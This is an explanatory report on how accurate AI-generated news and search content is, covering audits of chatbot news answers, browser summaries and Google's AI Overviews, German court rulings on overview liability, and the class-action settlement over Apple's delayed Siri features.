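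Companies that send notifications have started to write them with AI summaries in mind. Courier, which sells software for sending notifications, advised its customers in 2026 to write alerts that make sense without any context, because the model turns vague text into "a fluent, confident guess". It also recommended grouping alerts deliberately, since the phone might otherwise combine unrelated ones. Apple released iOS 27 on 14 September 2026, but no public test shows whether its news summaries are more accurate than the ones Apple withdrew.

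### What journalists found when they questioned AI assistants

The largest test of AI on news covers chatbots rather than notification summaries. In late May and early June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages. The questions came from audiences and included "Why did the US bomb Yemen?" and "Is Türkiye in the EU?" Each broadcaster asked the assistants to use that broadcaster's reporting where possible. Its journalists then rated the answers on accuracy, sourcing, context, whether they separated fact from opinion, and whether they added editorial comment.

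Journalists judged that 45% of 2,709 answers had at least one significant problem and 81% had at least a minor one. Sourcing was the most common fault, with significant problems in 31% of answers. These included giving no source or citing a page that did not support the claim, so an answer with a sourcing problem could still be true. Significant accuracy problems affected 20% of answers. The headline of the EBU's press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), therefore overstates the result by saying that assistants misrepresent the news 45% of the time.

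Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, compared with 30 to 37% for the other three assistants, because 72% of its answers had bad sourcing. All four had similar rates of significant accuracy problems, between 18 and 22%.

Many of the factual errors involved outdated information. Weeks after Pope Francis died, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each gave at least one broadcaster an answer naming him as the current pope, and one of Copilot's answers also gave the date of his death. Copilot described a bird flu vaccine trial in Oxford as under way, based on a BBC article from 2006. Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of answers about the Myanmar earthquake's death toll had a significant problem, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

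The assistants refused to answer only 17 of the 3,113 questions, which included extra ones that individual broadcasters chose. They sometimes corrected users who were right. When Finland's broadcaster asked why NASA's astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini answered that they had not been and suggested that the user might be thinking of a science fiction film. In fact, two astronauts had spent nine months on a mission planned for eight days.

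The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024, so comparing its answers from the two rounds gives some idea of the trend. The share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37% in about six months. The real improvement may be larger, because the first round used paid versions of three of the four assistants and the second used free versions. But the share with significant accuracy problems fell only from 31% to 25%, which could be due to chance with 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second.

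The broadcasters have a stake in the results, because they want more control over how AI companies use their journalism and are pressing regulators to act. Their journalists also had to judge which problems were "significant" and which were minor. But the journalists knew the stories well and could spot a missing nuance that an outsider would overlook. The published examples, such as naming the wrong pope, are errors by anyone's standard.

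The EBU said it hoped to repeat the research regularly, but no second international round seems to have appeared by summer 2026. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), a July report on an EBU event, still used the 2025 figures.

### An audit of summaries in web browsers

A much larger audit reached a more favourable conclusion. In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) tested the summary functions built into Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's browser, Comet. They used software to open political news articles from 15 American outlets and save each browser's standard summary, collecting 41,331 summaries of 13,777 articles in February and March 2026.

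The researchers then had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 split each summary into sentences and compare every sentence with the article. It marked a sentence as supported if the article backed every fact in it, contradicted if the article conflicted with any of them, and unverifiable if the article did neither. In the average summary, 82.8% of sentences were supported, 2.5% were contradicted and 14.7% were unverifiable.

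| Browser | Sentences supported | Contradicted | Unverifiable | Summaries with every sentence supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge | 88.3% | 1.8% | 9.9% | 25.3% |
| Comet | 83.4% | 2.4% | 14.3% | 42.1% |
| Chrome | 76.6% | 3.3% | 20.1% | 12.1% |

Edge had the best average, but Comet produced the most summaries with no unsupported sentences. Even so, fewer than half of Comet's summaries met that standard, since a summary has about ten sentences and any one of them could be unsupported.

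Most of the slips were small. Human annotators checked 880 sentences from 90 summaries and agreed with GPT-5.5 on 94%, which is reassuring because one language model might overlook another's mistakes. Of the 144 sentences that an annotator marked as unverifiable, 19 added correct background, such as that two stock indices were Indian, and another 19 drew on something else on the web page, such as the title of an embedded video. Only nine of the 880 sentences contained an invented claim, but each was in a different summary, so one summary in ten included something made up.

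One of the 19 contradicted sentences said that Donald Trump had not tried to make peace with his former rival Nikki Haley, when the article said he had made few attempts. Eleven of the 19 attributed a statement or action to the wrong person or group. According to Xia and colleagues, this often happens when a summariser combines claims about different people. For example, if one official predicts a strike and another predicts a shortage, the summary may say that both officials predicted both.

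Xia and colleagues excluded some failures that a user might encounter. They discarded 628 Chrome summaries because screenshots showed a CAPTCHA, a test meant to block automated visitors. Chrome had sometimes produced a plausible summary anyway. They discarded only seven summaries each for Edge and Comet. The exclusion was reasonable, because ordinary readers meet fewer CAPTCHAs than a program that opens thousands of pages. However, the figures don't show how often a browser summarises an article it cannot read.

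### Why the two results differ

Xia and colleagues write that their finding "revises the pessimistic picture" from earlier audits, including the EBU and BBC study. It does so only in part, because the browsers had an easier task. To answer an open question, an assistant has to search for reports, judge which are reliable and current, and reconcile those that disagree. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) notes that this is especially hard for fresh news, because the events happened after the model's training ended. A browser summarising the page on the screen skips these steps and can't make the kind of sourcing error that caused most of Gemini's bad marks.

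The two tests also judged accuracy differently. In the browser audit, GPT-5.5 compared each summary only with its article, while the broadcasters' journalists compared each answer with what they knew about the world. In the broadcasters' test, a 2006 BBC article on bird flu led Copilot to give a false answer, but a faithful summary of that article would have scored well in the browser audit.

The figures are confusing mainly because they count different things. The broadcasters found a significant accuracy problem in 20% of assistants' answers, while the browser audit's main figure, 2.5%, is a share of sentences. The 90 summaries that humans checked contained 19 sentences that contradicted the article, one of which corrected a mistake in it. If the other 18 were all in different summaries, one summary in five contradicted its article somewhere, which matches the broadcasters' 20%. The match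 is partly a coincidence, because many of the contradictions were trivial and some summaries may have contained more than one, but the two results are still much closer than they look.

The models had also changed between the two rounds of data collection, which were at least eight months apart, and the BBC's own comparison suggests that assistants were improving. Nobody has given the same models both tasks with the same judges, so it is impossible to tell how much of the gap comes from better models and how much from the easier task. The browser results are good evidence that current products can condense a full article without inventing much, but not that the assistants' problems with breaking news have gone away.

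### From articles to alerts

Neither study tested notifications, so their results could overstate or understate how often notification summaries are wrong. A headline contains few facts, so a summary has fewer to get wrong. Pandey and colleagues also found that the output of Apple's general on-device model was fairly faithful to the text, but they could not test the specialised version that writes notification summaries.

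A stack of alerts tends to lead a summariser to combine claims about different people, and it offers much less context for keeping them apart than full articles do. Xia and colleagues removed 185 articles of under 100 words because they considered them too short to summarise meaningfully, and most news alerts are far shorter than that. Mistakes are also harder to spot in a short summary. Readers of a ten-sentence summary may notice a mistake because of the other nine sentences, but "Netanyahu arrested" was the whole message.

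A summary can mislead even if every word is true. In one case from the browser audit, the article began with the news that a fire was under control and then described how it had started. The summaries gave the same facts but put the outbreak first, and the measured level of fear rose. If a lock screen had room for only one of those facts, the choice would determine whether readers thought the fire was still burning.

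Researchers could measure the error rate fairly simply. Volunteers could let them save a random sample of alerts along with the summaries, and journalists could judge whether each summary would make a reader believe something false. The sample would need to separate single alerts from grouped ones, and news from private messages, because errors tend to cluster. It would also need to be large, because if one summary in a thousand were seriously false, a sample of 1,000 would have about a 37% chance of containing none.

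In January 2025, Apple encouraged people to report any summary they found "unexpected", but these reports can't replace such a test, because someone who believes a false summary has no reason to report it. In the BBC's research, just over a third of British adults said they completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately, as did almost half of those under 35.

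## How often are Google's AI Overviews wrong?

Unlike notification summaries, AI Overviews (the AI-written answers at the top of Google's search results) are easy for outsiders to collect and check, and several research teams have checked thousands of them. In early 2026, overviews correctly answered about nine in ten short factual questions, but the linked pages often didn't fully support those answers. On harder medical questions, overviews left out most of what doctors wanted patients to know.

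### Glue on pizza

Google announced in May 2024 that it was bringing AI Overviews to everyone in the United States. Within weeks, people were sharing strange ones on social media. One suggested using glue to make cheese stick to pizza, and another gave a serious answer to the question "How many rocks should I eat?"

In *AI Overviews*, a blog post from the same month, Google mostly blamed odd questions and poor web pages. Almost nobody had asked about eating rocks before, and hardly any web pages discussed it seriously, a gap usually called a "data void". The overview linked to a satirical piece on the subject that a geological software company had republished. The glue tip came from a discussion forum. Google added that many of the screenshots were fake, including some that showed dangerous advice about smoking while pregnant.

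The company said it had made more than a dozen improvements. It limited the use of satire and forum posts, got better at detecting nonsensical questions, and tightened the rules for health topics. In June, Roytburg (2024) reported in *The 'Google bombing' 2000s trend is back* that the glue advice was still appearing after the announcement. Google bombing was a prank that pushed a chosen page to the top of the results. In 2005, a search for "miserable failure" led to George W. Bush's official biography.

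In the blog post, Google made two claims that outsiders could later test. It said that overviews generally don't hallucinate as other AI products do, because they show only information that top web results back up. It also said that overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets, the passages that Google copies from a web page to answer a search, but it didn't say how accurate snippets were. The one precise figure in the post was fewer than one content policy violation in every seven million queries. That figure counts overviews that were, for instance, harmful or obscene, but not ones that only got a fact wrong, such as the year of a battle.

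### From question to overview

Google's systems first decide whether to show an overview. They are supposed to show one when it would add something to the ordinary results and they are confident of its quality, but Google doesn't publish the criteria. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) studied these decisions from outside by running tens of thousands of searches. Overviews appeared for 84% of searches that began with "how" but only 3% of two-word searches. A mistake at this stage produces an overview for a question that shouldn't have had one, such as the question about rocks.

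The system then fetches pages from Google's web index. It may find a joke, an outdated page or a page about a different company with a similar name. Google describes its sources as top web results, but almost 30% of the cited websites that Xu and colleagues found did not appear on the first page of results for the same search.

Next, a version of Google's Gemini model writes an answer from the fetched pages. It can misread them, mix up facts about different subjects or add something from its training. One overview described Artemis II as a crewed mission that orbits the Moon, although according to a page it cited, the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit.

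An overview also needs links so that readers can check it, but the linked pages may not contain its claims. One overview said that AXS sold tickets for the Coachella music festival. None of its cited pages mentioned AXS, though the claim may still have been true. Outsiders can't tell whether Google's system chooses its links before or after it writes the text.

Google also seems to run a final check that catches some bad overviews before they appear on the screen. In *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) searched for advice on pregnancy and baby care and found 157 overviews in the code of the results pages that Google had hidden from users. About 16% of the hidden overviews had little to do with the question, compared with 1% of the visible ones, and many contained anti-abortion or anti-vaccination material.

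### Right answers with inadequate links

Accuracy is whether an answer is true, grounding is whether the cited source supports it, and completeness is whether it includes what the reader needs. Suppose someone asks when a museum opens on Sundays, and the overview gives ten o'clock. If that is right but the link leads to a page about weekday hours, the answer is accurate but ungrounded. If the linked page lists ten o'clock but the museum has since changed its hours, the answer is grounded but inaccurate. If the time is right and the source supports it, but the overview omits that the museum is closed this week for repairs, the answer is accurate and grounded but incomplete.

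For the best-known audit, The New York Times asked Oumi, a startup that sells tools for building AI models, to test overviews on SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 difficult factual questions with known answers. A program entered each question into Google, trying again if no overview appeared, and saved the overview and the passages it linked to. Oumi used OpenAI's GPT-5 to check whether each overview answered the question correctly, and its own model, HallOumi++, to check whether the linked passages supported each sentence. Oumi ran the test in October 2025, when Gemini 2 wrote the overviews, and again in February 2026, after Google had switched to Gemini 3.

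The accuracy of Google's AI Overviews rose from 85% in October to 91% in February, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. But among the correct answers, the share that the links did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%. The share of all overviews that were both correct and fully supported therefore fell from about 54% (63% of 85%) to about 40% (44% of 91%), close to the 39% that Oumi itself reports for February.

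| Overviews | October 2025 (Gemini 2) | February 2026 (Gemini 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and fully supported | 54% | 40% |
| Correct but not fully supported | 31% | 51% |
| Wrong | 15% | 9% |

The upgrade to Gemini 3 therefore removed two-fifths of the wrong answers, but the share of overviews that a careful reader could confirm by following the links fell by a quarter. The upgrade helps readers who never click the links, but those who check everything will more often find that the linked passage doesn't show whether the answer is right.

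The drop in grounding may look worse than it is, because "fully supported" is a strict test. An overview fails if it contains one unsupported claim, however minor, so longer overviews fail more often. If each claim independently had a 95% chance of being supported, an overview with five claims would pass 77% of the time and one with twelve would pass 54% of the time. Oumi doesn't say whether Gemini 3 wrote longer overviews, but it does say that about 67% of individual claims were supported in the February round.

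Oumi also checked claims only against the linked passages, though Gemini may have seen the rest of the page or other pages. Oumi dropped any overview if it could not find a passage for every link. People checked only a small sample of the AI judges' verdicts, which included 25 accurate overviews for the grounding judge. Oumi has a commercial interest, since the audit advertises a model that detects unsupported claims.

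Google told the Times that the study had "serious holes". A spokesperson objected that SimpleQA contains some wrong answers and doesn't resemble what people search for. Google prefers its own version, which has fact-checked answers to about a quarter of the questions. Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores on the two versions differ by no more than about three percentage points. That is a fair reply to the complaint about wrong answers, but it doesn't address whether the questions resemble real searches. People who ask easier questions than SimpleQA's probably see fewer errors. But Oumi's accuracy score covers only the answer to the question, so an overview marked correct could still contain false background information. Neither complaint affects the grounding result much, because the grounding judge didn't use SimpleQA's answers.

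### What people were searching for that spring

On each of 40 days in March and April 2026, Xu and colleagues collected trending queries from Google's public list, which covers 19 subjects. They ran 55,393 searches from Virginia, each in a fresh browser with no search history. Overviews appeared on 13.7% of them. The rate was 65% for searches phrased as questions and 9.5% for the rest.

The researchers then had a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, break the overviews into 98,020 separate claims, about 13 per overview, and compare each with the full text of every page that the overview cited. The cited pages supported 89% of the claims. No cited page mentioned another 7.0%, a cited page contradicted 2.7%, and the cited pages disagreed with each other about 1.4%. Two people rechecked 100 of Grok's verdicts and disagreed with two, in both cases because Grok had rated the claim too favorably.

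About 42% of the overviews had support for every claim. That is close to Oumi's 44% of correct answers, although the audits' figures for individual claims, 89% and 67%, are far apart. The similarity is partly luck, because the audits used different questions and standards. As with the browser summaries, a modest error rate per claim still affects more than half of the overviews.

The 11% figure probably overstates the problem because the researchers' program could not read social media posts or videos, which made up 14% of the sources. If every unsupported claim in an overview that cited such a source were in fact supported, the rate would drop to about 5.3%. That assumption is slightly too generous, since a video that supports a claim doesn't cancel out another cited page that contradicts it. If only those claims that no readable page mentioned are assumed to be supported, the rate is about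 6.7%.

Live information also caused false alarms. Overviews about the weather took current temperatures from Google's data feeds, but the program sometimes saved the cited pages hours or days later, when the numbers had changed. This explains much of the low result for the climate category, where the cited pages supported only 48% of claims.

The sample was also unusual, because half of the searches were about sport and trending topics leave out most of the obscure questions people ask a search engine. Only 74 of the overviews were about health. In those, the cited pages supported 95% of the claims, the best result for any subject, and the researchers suspected that Google applies stricter rules to health. Larger studies of health questions have been much less reassuring.

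### Health questions

In April 2025, Hu and colleagues ran 1,508 Google searches about pregnancy and baby care. They took most from a public collection of real Bing searches and rewrote some in positive and negative versions, such as whether juice is "safe" or "unsafe" for infants. All were full questions, and 84% brought up an AI Overview.

An overview and a featured snippet appeared together on 322 results pages. The researchers compared each pair by hand and found conflicts in 32%. Direct contradictions, such as "safe" against "unsafe", were rare, at under 2%. In most conflicts, the two answers gave different numbers, conditions or levels of risk.

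These conflicts offer a rough test of Google's claim that overviews are as accurate as featured snippets. When two answers contradict each other, at least one must be wrong, so if the errors were shared equally, each feature would have been wrong in at least 16% of these searches. Counting only direct contradictions and mismatched numbers lowers that to about 10%. Even this is uncertain, because good sources may give different figures for, say, how long baby acne lasts. If the two features were equally accurate, that may reflect the weakness of the snippets as much as the strength of the overviews.

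Only 11% of the overviews and 7% of the snippets advised readers to consult a health professional. Hu and colleagues call this a critical gap. But many questions about babies don't need such advice, and the researchers accept that nobody has established which ones do.

In September 2026, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues ran a much larger health audit, *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026). They entered 3,611 questions into Google from HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations OpenAI built to test AI models. Physicians had written a marking scheme for each question, typically with about a dozen criteria. An answer might gain seven points for explaining that antibiotics don't treat viral infections, or lose eight for recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one. Overviews appeared for 96% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 marked them. In an earlier comparison,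 GPT-4.1 had agreed with physicians slightly more closely than physicians agreed with one another.

The overviews earned 38% of the available points, scoring 54% on accuracy and 22% on completeness. Nearly nine in ten of the accuracy points they lost were for leaving something out, so the accuracy score doesn't mean that 46% of what they said was false. The marking schemes were also designed for slightly longer answers than Google's, which averaged 283 words.

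The stated errors are more worrying. For 2,065 of the overviews, physicians had listed at least one specific false or potentially harmful claim to avoid, and 22% of those overviews made such a claim. One advised checking blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. That is about 13% of all 3,474 overviews that the researchers marked, which is a minimum because the other overviews had no listed claims to check against. Where the marking scheme included a general check for factual errors, 93% of overviews passed, but 28% of those that passed also made one of the specific claims that physicians had warned against.

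The overviews directed people to care with the right urgency in 95% of the 413 emergency conversations, but not in the other 20 or so.

Most people don't search with questions like these, which averaged 44 words and included whole conversations pasted into the search box. The main conclusions held when the researchers kept only single messages of 44 words or fewer, but 44 words is still long for a Google search. The 22% figure therefore applies to detailed medical questions for which doctors could foresee a particular mistake. Someone who looks up the symptoms of a cold probably faces less risk.

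In January 2026, before this audit, the Guardian published an investigation headlined "Google AI Overviews put people at risk of harm with misleading health advice". Google had said in 2024 that it removes individual overviews that break its content policies. Removing a bad overview protects the next person who types the same question, but it does little for someone who words the question differently unless Google also fixes the cause of the mistake.

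### Why the grounding figures differ

Agnoli and colleagues also tested grounding, with an older public version of Oumi's checking model. They excluded many statements for being headings, having no citation or citing a page they could not read. The model rated 47% of the remaining 12,175 as supported. It was stricter than people, so the researchers corrected for its mistakes and estimated that 57% were supported, with an uncertainty range of 45% to 69%. Of all the statements in the overviews, 21% were factual claims with no citation.

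The three audits' figures for grounding range from 57% to 89%, partly because the researchers compared the claims with different amounts of text.

| Audit | Questions | Text used to check a claim | Claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oumi | Difficult trivia | Only the linked passages | 67% |
| Xu and colleagues | Trending searches | Full text of every page the overview cited | 89% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Detailed health questions | The pages cited for that statement | 57% |

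Xu and colleagues used the most lenient test, accepting support for a claim from anywhere on about eight pages. This is a sensible way to check whether the system made something up. But readers are more likely to follow the link beside the sentence they doubt, so the stricter tests are closer to their experience.

The results also depend on the questions asked. In the health audit, support was somewhat lower for complicated questions than for simple ones. About 18% of overviews on high-risk questions cited no sources, compared with 6% on low-risk ones. Nobody has run all three checks on the same set of overviews, so it is impossible to say how much of the gap between their results comes from the questions, the checking models or the amount of text.

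### Do good citations mean a good answer?

In the health audit, how well an overview was supported by its sources had almost no correlation (0.01) with its score for accuracy and completeness. Overviews that cited no sources scored 40%, and those that cited sources scored 39%.

Agnoli and colleagues offer several explanations. The web pages may be outdated or fall short of medical consensus, so copying them faithfully would repeat their errors. Gemini may rely mainly on what it learned in training. Or the system may write its answer first and then look for pages that seem to match. The audit doesn't show which explanation is right. The last two would also fit Oumi's result, since a newer model with more built-in knowledge could give more correct answers while its links got worse.

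Measurement problems may explain some of the missing correlation. The grounding score covered only about half of the statements, and the checking model disagreed with people on 19 of 100. Random mistakes of that kind make any real relationship look weaker. Completeness also has little to do with citations, because an overview can support every sentence with a source and still omit the symptom that should send someone to hospital.

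Better sources may not help much either. Xu and colleagues found that an overview's claims were about as likely to match its sources whether or not those sources were credible. On average, the cited websites were more credible than the first page of results as a whole, but slightly less credible than the top result. Agnoli and colleagues found that overviews on health leaned more towards commercial publishers such as WebMD and Healthline, while the top five results included more hospitals and public health bodies.

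The row of links in an overview makes it look carefully checked. The links are useful to readers who open them, but few do. A randomised experiment that Xu and colleagues cite found that overviews cut clicks on ordinary results by 38%.

### Tens of millions of errors an hour?

The most widely repeated number from the Times article, which the Miami Herald also published, is that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. This number can be reconstructed from Google's search volume, which is more than five trillion searches a year, according to Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews*. That is about 570 million an hour, and 9% of that is 51 million.

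This wrongly assumes that every search produces an overview. Google knows the true share for all searches. If it is 13.7%, as it was for trending queries, Google shows about 78 million overviews an hour, and a 9% error rate gives about 7 million wrong answers. For even 20 million wrong answers an hour, overviews would have to appear on 39% of searches, which is possible. The health audits found them on 84% and 96% of searches, but those searches were all questions or long descriptions, whereas two-word searches made up 41% of the trending sample.

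The 9% error rate also comes from SimpleQA, whose questions are difficult, so the rate for everyday searches could be lower. But counting one answer per overview misses errors in the rest of the overview. Xu and colleagues found that cited pages contradicted roughly one claim for every three overviews. At 78 million overviews an hour, that comes to about 27 million such claims, though these would include minor discrepancies about lunar orbits and temperatures that had changed since the overview appeared.

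So "tens of millions" could be right for individual claims, but several million is a better guess for wrong answers to the question asked. Both figures are very rough, and retellings inflate them. The site Feedbagel, in its digest of Landymore's *Analysis Finds Google's AI Overviews Serve Misinformation at Massive Scale*, refers to "roughly five trillion incorrect answers", which is about the total number of searches Google handles in a year.

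Totals like these don't measure how many people were misled. Some users notice the error. One user in the Times article got an overview about the wrestler Hulk Hogan and saw, just below it, a Daily Mail headline about his death that contradicted the overview. Other users would have found the same false claim on an ordinary web page if there had been no overview. The Decoder points out that Oumi's study didn't test whether traditional results would have served users better.

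### Are overviews Google's own words?

The average error rate hardly matters to a business that an overview falsely accuses of fraud. In January 2026, two related publishing companies in Munich discovered that a Google search for one of their names with the German word for "scam", which autocomplete suggested, produced an overview that began with "Yes". It went on to describe dubious business practices, including subscription traps and frequent name changes. One of its main sources was a law firm's warning about a different business.

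Browser summaries make the same kind of mistake when they attribute one official's words to another. *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* (Forrester, 2026) calls it "entity conflation". Each fact may be true, but the overview attaches it to the wrong company.

The publishers' lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to the email address they had used and referred them to an online form. They filled it in, and three weeks later Google asked for more information. The publishers went to court, and on 28 May the Munich I Regional Court granted most of what they wanted. Its judgment, LG München I (2026), is an interim injunction that awards no damages but forbids Google to repeat the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

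Google argued that it was only a search engine displaying other people's information. Under German case law, a search engine normally has to act only after someone notifies it of an obvious violation. The judges accepted that rule for ordinary results, because nobody could use the web without search engines and no search engine could check every page it lists. But they gave several reasons for treating overviews differently.

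The court said that an overview is a new text with its own wording and structure. This one included advice for victims and, more importantly, made claims that none of the linked pages contained, such as a connection between the publishers and another firm. Google alone controls the system that wrote those claims, and it can check an overview against its sources without contacting the websites' owners. The court also noted that people don't need overviews to search the web. It therefore held Google directly responsible for the overview as its own statement, and denied it the protection that European law gives to companies that only host or list other people's content.

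Google also argued that users know they shouldn't trust AI blindly and can follow the links. The judges replied that the chance to disprove a statement doesn't excuse whoever made it. German courts already apply this principle to newspaper headlines, since many people read only the front page. The judges added that an overview would lose much of the usefulness Google claims for it if users had to check every link. The audits somewhat strengthen this argument, because a reader who does check will often find that the linked page doesn't support the claim.

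The court was also concerned that the publishers would otherwise have nobody to sue, because the websites had never made the accusations. And if Google had to remove only obvious falsehoods, it could leave up any that took some effort to disprove.

Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, calls the falsehood "ordinary enough" and the court's theory of liability unusual. How much the theory would require of Google is less clear. The judges wrote that it might be reasonable to expect Google to check an overview only after a complaint, but they didn't have to decide this because the publishers had complained twice. If higher courts adopt that limit, Google could keep publishing overviews without checking each one first, but it would have to investigate complaints properly.

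Google said on 12 June that it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026). No decision on the appeal seems to have been published by early December. German courts disagree. Days after the Munich judgment, the Berlin II Regional Court treated overviews as merely a "new search result format" that gathers content from other websites, according to The Decoder's *Berlin court rules Google's AI Overviews are just a new search format*. The facts of the two cases differed, as the law firm SKW Schwarz notes in *KI Flash* (2026), so the rulings may conflict less than they appear to. By late October, Forrester counted two German courts that treated AI answers as the platform's own speech.

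Companies may also be able to sue under competition law. According to heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI*, the Frankfurt Regional Court has accepted that a false AI answer can, under certain conditions, count as unfairly impeding a competitor. In the United States, California passed a law in 2025 that stops defendants from arguing that an AI system "autonomously caused the harm". They can still dispute whether the system caused the harm and whether anyone could have foreseen it, according to DLA Piper (2026).

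## What happens when an advertised AI feature does not arrive?

Notification summaries and AI Overviews made mistakes after they reached users. By contrast, Apple advertised a "more personalized" Siri for months before it worked well enough to release, and iPhone owners got a version of it only in September 2026.

### What Apple promised

Apple presented the new Siri in a pre-recorded video at its annual developers' conference on 10 June 2024, according to Axios' *Meet "Apple Intelligence," the iPhone maker's flavor of AI* (2024). In a press release the same day, Apple (2024) described three new abilities. Siri would understand what was on the screen, so a user who received a friend's new address could tell Siri to add it to the friend's contact card. It would carry out hundreds of actions in and across apps, such as sending someone the photos from Saturday's barbecue. It would also use the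 user's messages and emails to answer questions like "When is Mom's flight landing?"

Finding out when Mom's flight lands is much harder for Siri than setting a timer. Siri has to identify Mom, find the message with her flight details, ignore her earlier trips and look up the current arrival time. If each step worked 95% of the time, and failures were independent, Siri would answer correctly about 81% of the time.

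Apple's press release was vague about timing. Apple Intelligence would arrive in beta that autumn, and "some features" would follow "over the course of the next year". Most of the text about Siri's harder abilities used the future tense, but one caption read that Siri "can now take hundreds of new actions in and across apps". A careful reader could tell that some features would come later, but not that these Siri abilities would be among them.

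Apple was less careful in its iPhone 16 advertisements that September, which showed a Siri feature that the phones on sale did not have. In a commercial called "More Personal Siri", the actor Bella Ramsey sees an acquaintance approaching and asks Siri for the name of the man from a meeting a couple of months earlier, and Siri answers at once.

### What went wrong

On 7 March 2025, Apple announced that it was postponing the features indefinitely, as MacTech's *Apple to pay $250 million to settle class action lawsuit* (2026) recounts. It also withdrew the advertisements, which had run for several months. Later that month, Apple moved responsibility for Siri from its head of AI, John Giannandrea, to Mike Rockwell, who had led development of the Vision Pro headset.

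Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, told The Wall Street Journal in June 2025 that the company had working software when it announced the Siri features, but could not make the first design reliable enough to meet customers' expectations. Apple therefore moved to a second design, which took longer. Bloomberg had reported in March that a senior Siri manager told staff the features worked properly between two-thirds and 80% of the time.

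The Information gave a less flattering account in April 2025, reporting that members of the Siri team were surprised by the 2024 presentation because they had never seen working versions of some of the features. The two accounts may be partly compatible, since a prototype can complete a chosen request long before it can handle requests from other people. But they differ on how much Apple had built when it filmed the video. No trial will resolve that disagreement, although Apple gave the buyers' lawyers 14,471 documents and detailed answers about the feature's development.

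In January 2026, Apple and Google announced that the next generation of Apple's models would be based on Google's Gemini. But in February, Bloomberg reported that testing had run into trouble and that Apple might push some features into later updates. Tsai (2026), in *Delayed Siri Features Settlement*, lists his own post on that further delay among almost two years of entries about the feature. In early May, an Associated Press story in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Apple still hadn't delivered the new Siri.

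### What Siri does in iOS 27

Apple finally introduced the rebuilt assistant, now called Siri AI, on 8 June 2026. The examples in its announcement (Apple, 2026) closely resemble those from 2024. Siri AI can find a restaurant that a friend recommended in a message, or a hotel confirmation number in an old email. It can answer questions about what is on the screen and take actions across apps. It can also do things Apple hadn't promised in 2024, such as answer general questions from the web and hold long conversations that users can reopen in a separate app. In the announcement, Apple credits its own models and doesn't mention Google.

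iOS 27 came out in September, about 27 months after the original presentation. Even then, Siri AI was still in beta, as AARP's *How to Claim Up to $95 From Apple's $250 Million Settlement* notes. It works on the iPhone 15 Pro and every iPhone 16, so people who bought those phones for the new Siri can now use it at no extra cost. Apple said in June that it would not initially offer Siri AI on iPhones in the European Union, or on any device in China. Its arrival ends the complaint that the feature doesn't exist, but leaves open how often it gets the flight right.

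### Landsheft v. Apple

Peter Landsheft sued Apple in federal court in California on 19 March 2025, 12 days after Apple announced the delay. The court combined his case with seven others. The buyers alleged that Apple had broken state consumer protection and false advertising laws by promoting features that did not exist. They said they would otherwise have paid less for the phones or not bought them.

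The buyers' lawyers set out both sides' arguments when they asked the court to approve a settlement in *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Approval* (Clarkson, Danitz, King and colleagues, 2026). According to the motion, Apple argued that it had said from the start that features would arrive over time, that it had already delivered more than 20 of them, and that people buy iPhones for many reasons unrelated to Siri.

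Counting features gives a custom emoji the same weight as a new assistant. The buyers cited a Morgan Stanley survey in which prospective buyers wanted the upgraded Siri more than any other Apple Intelligence feature. Apple's reply that people had other reasons to buy is stronger, because the buyers had to show that the advertisements made them pay more.

They tried to do so with a conjoint survey, in which people choose between products with different features and prices, and researchers use those choices to estimate what each feature is worth. Their expert estimated that an "AI Enhanced Siri" added 5.5% to the value of an iPhone. At an average price of about $1,110, that is $61.06 per phone, or about $2.26 billion for the 37 million phones concerned.

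That estimate compares a phone that has the feature with one that lacks it, but the buyers were going to get the feature late. Apple argued that the damages would disappear once it delivered. The buyers' lawyers took the risk seriously, because a court had refused to certify a class in a case against Hewlett-Packard after a software update gave customers what they had paid for. But someone who bought an iPhone 16 in September 2024 and keeps it for four years will have had the advertised Siri for only half of that time.

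Apple and the buyers reached an outline agreement on 8 December 2025, five days after Apple filed its last brief asking the judge to dismiss the case, so she never had to rule on that request. They published the terms on 5 May 2026. Apple will pay $250 million, about 11% of the buyers' estimate of their losses, and will get none of it back, however few people claim.

Apple did not admit wrongdoing. It said it had settled claims about "the availability of two additional features" to stay focused on its products. The *Order Granting Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement*, issued by a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California on 17 July 2026, makes no finding about whether the advertisements were misleading.

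The approval is only preliminary. It let the lawyers notify buyers and collect claims, but the judge could still reject the settlement at the final hearing on 24 February 2027 (Lake, 2026, *What is the Apple Siri settlement?*). Nobody will receive money before then, and an appeal would delay payment further.

US residents can file one claim for each iPhone 15 Pro, iPhone 15 Pro Max or iPhone 16 model, including the 16e, that they bought in the United States between 10 June 2024 and 29 March 2025, other than for resale. They must also state that they bought the phone expecting to receive one of the new Siri features and did not receive it. The deadline is 21 December 2026.

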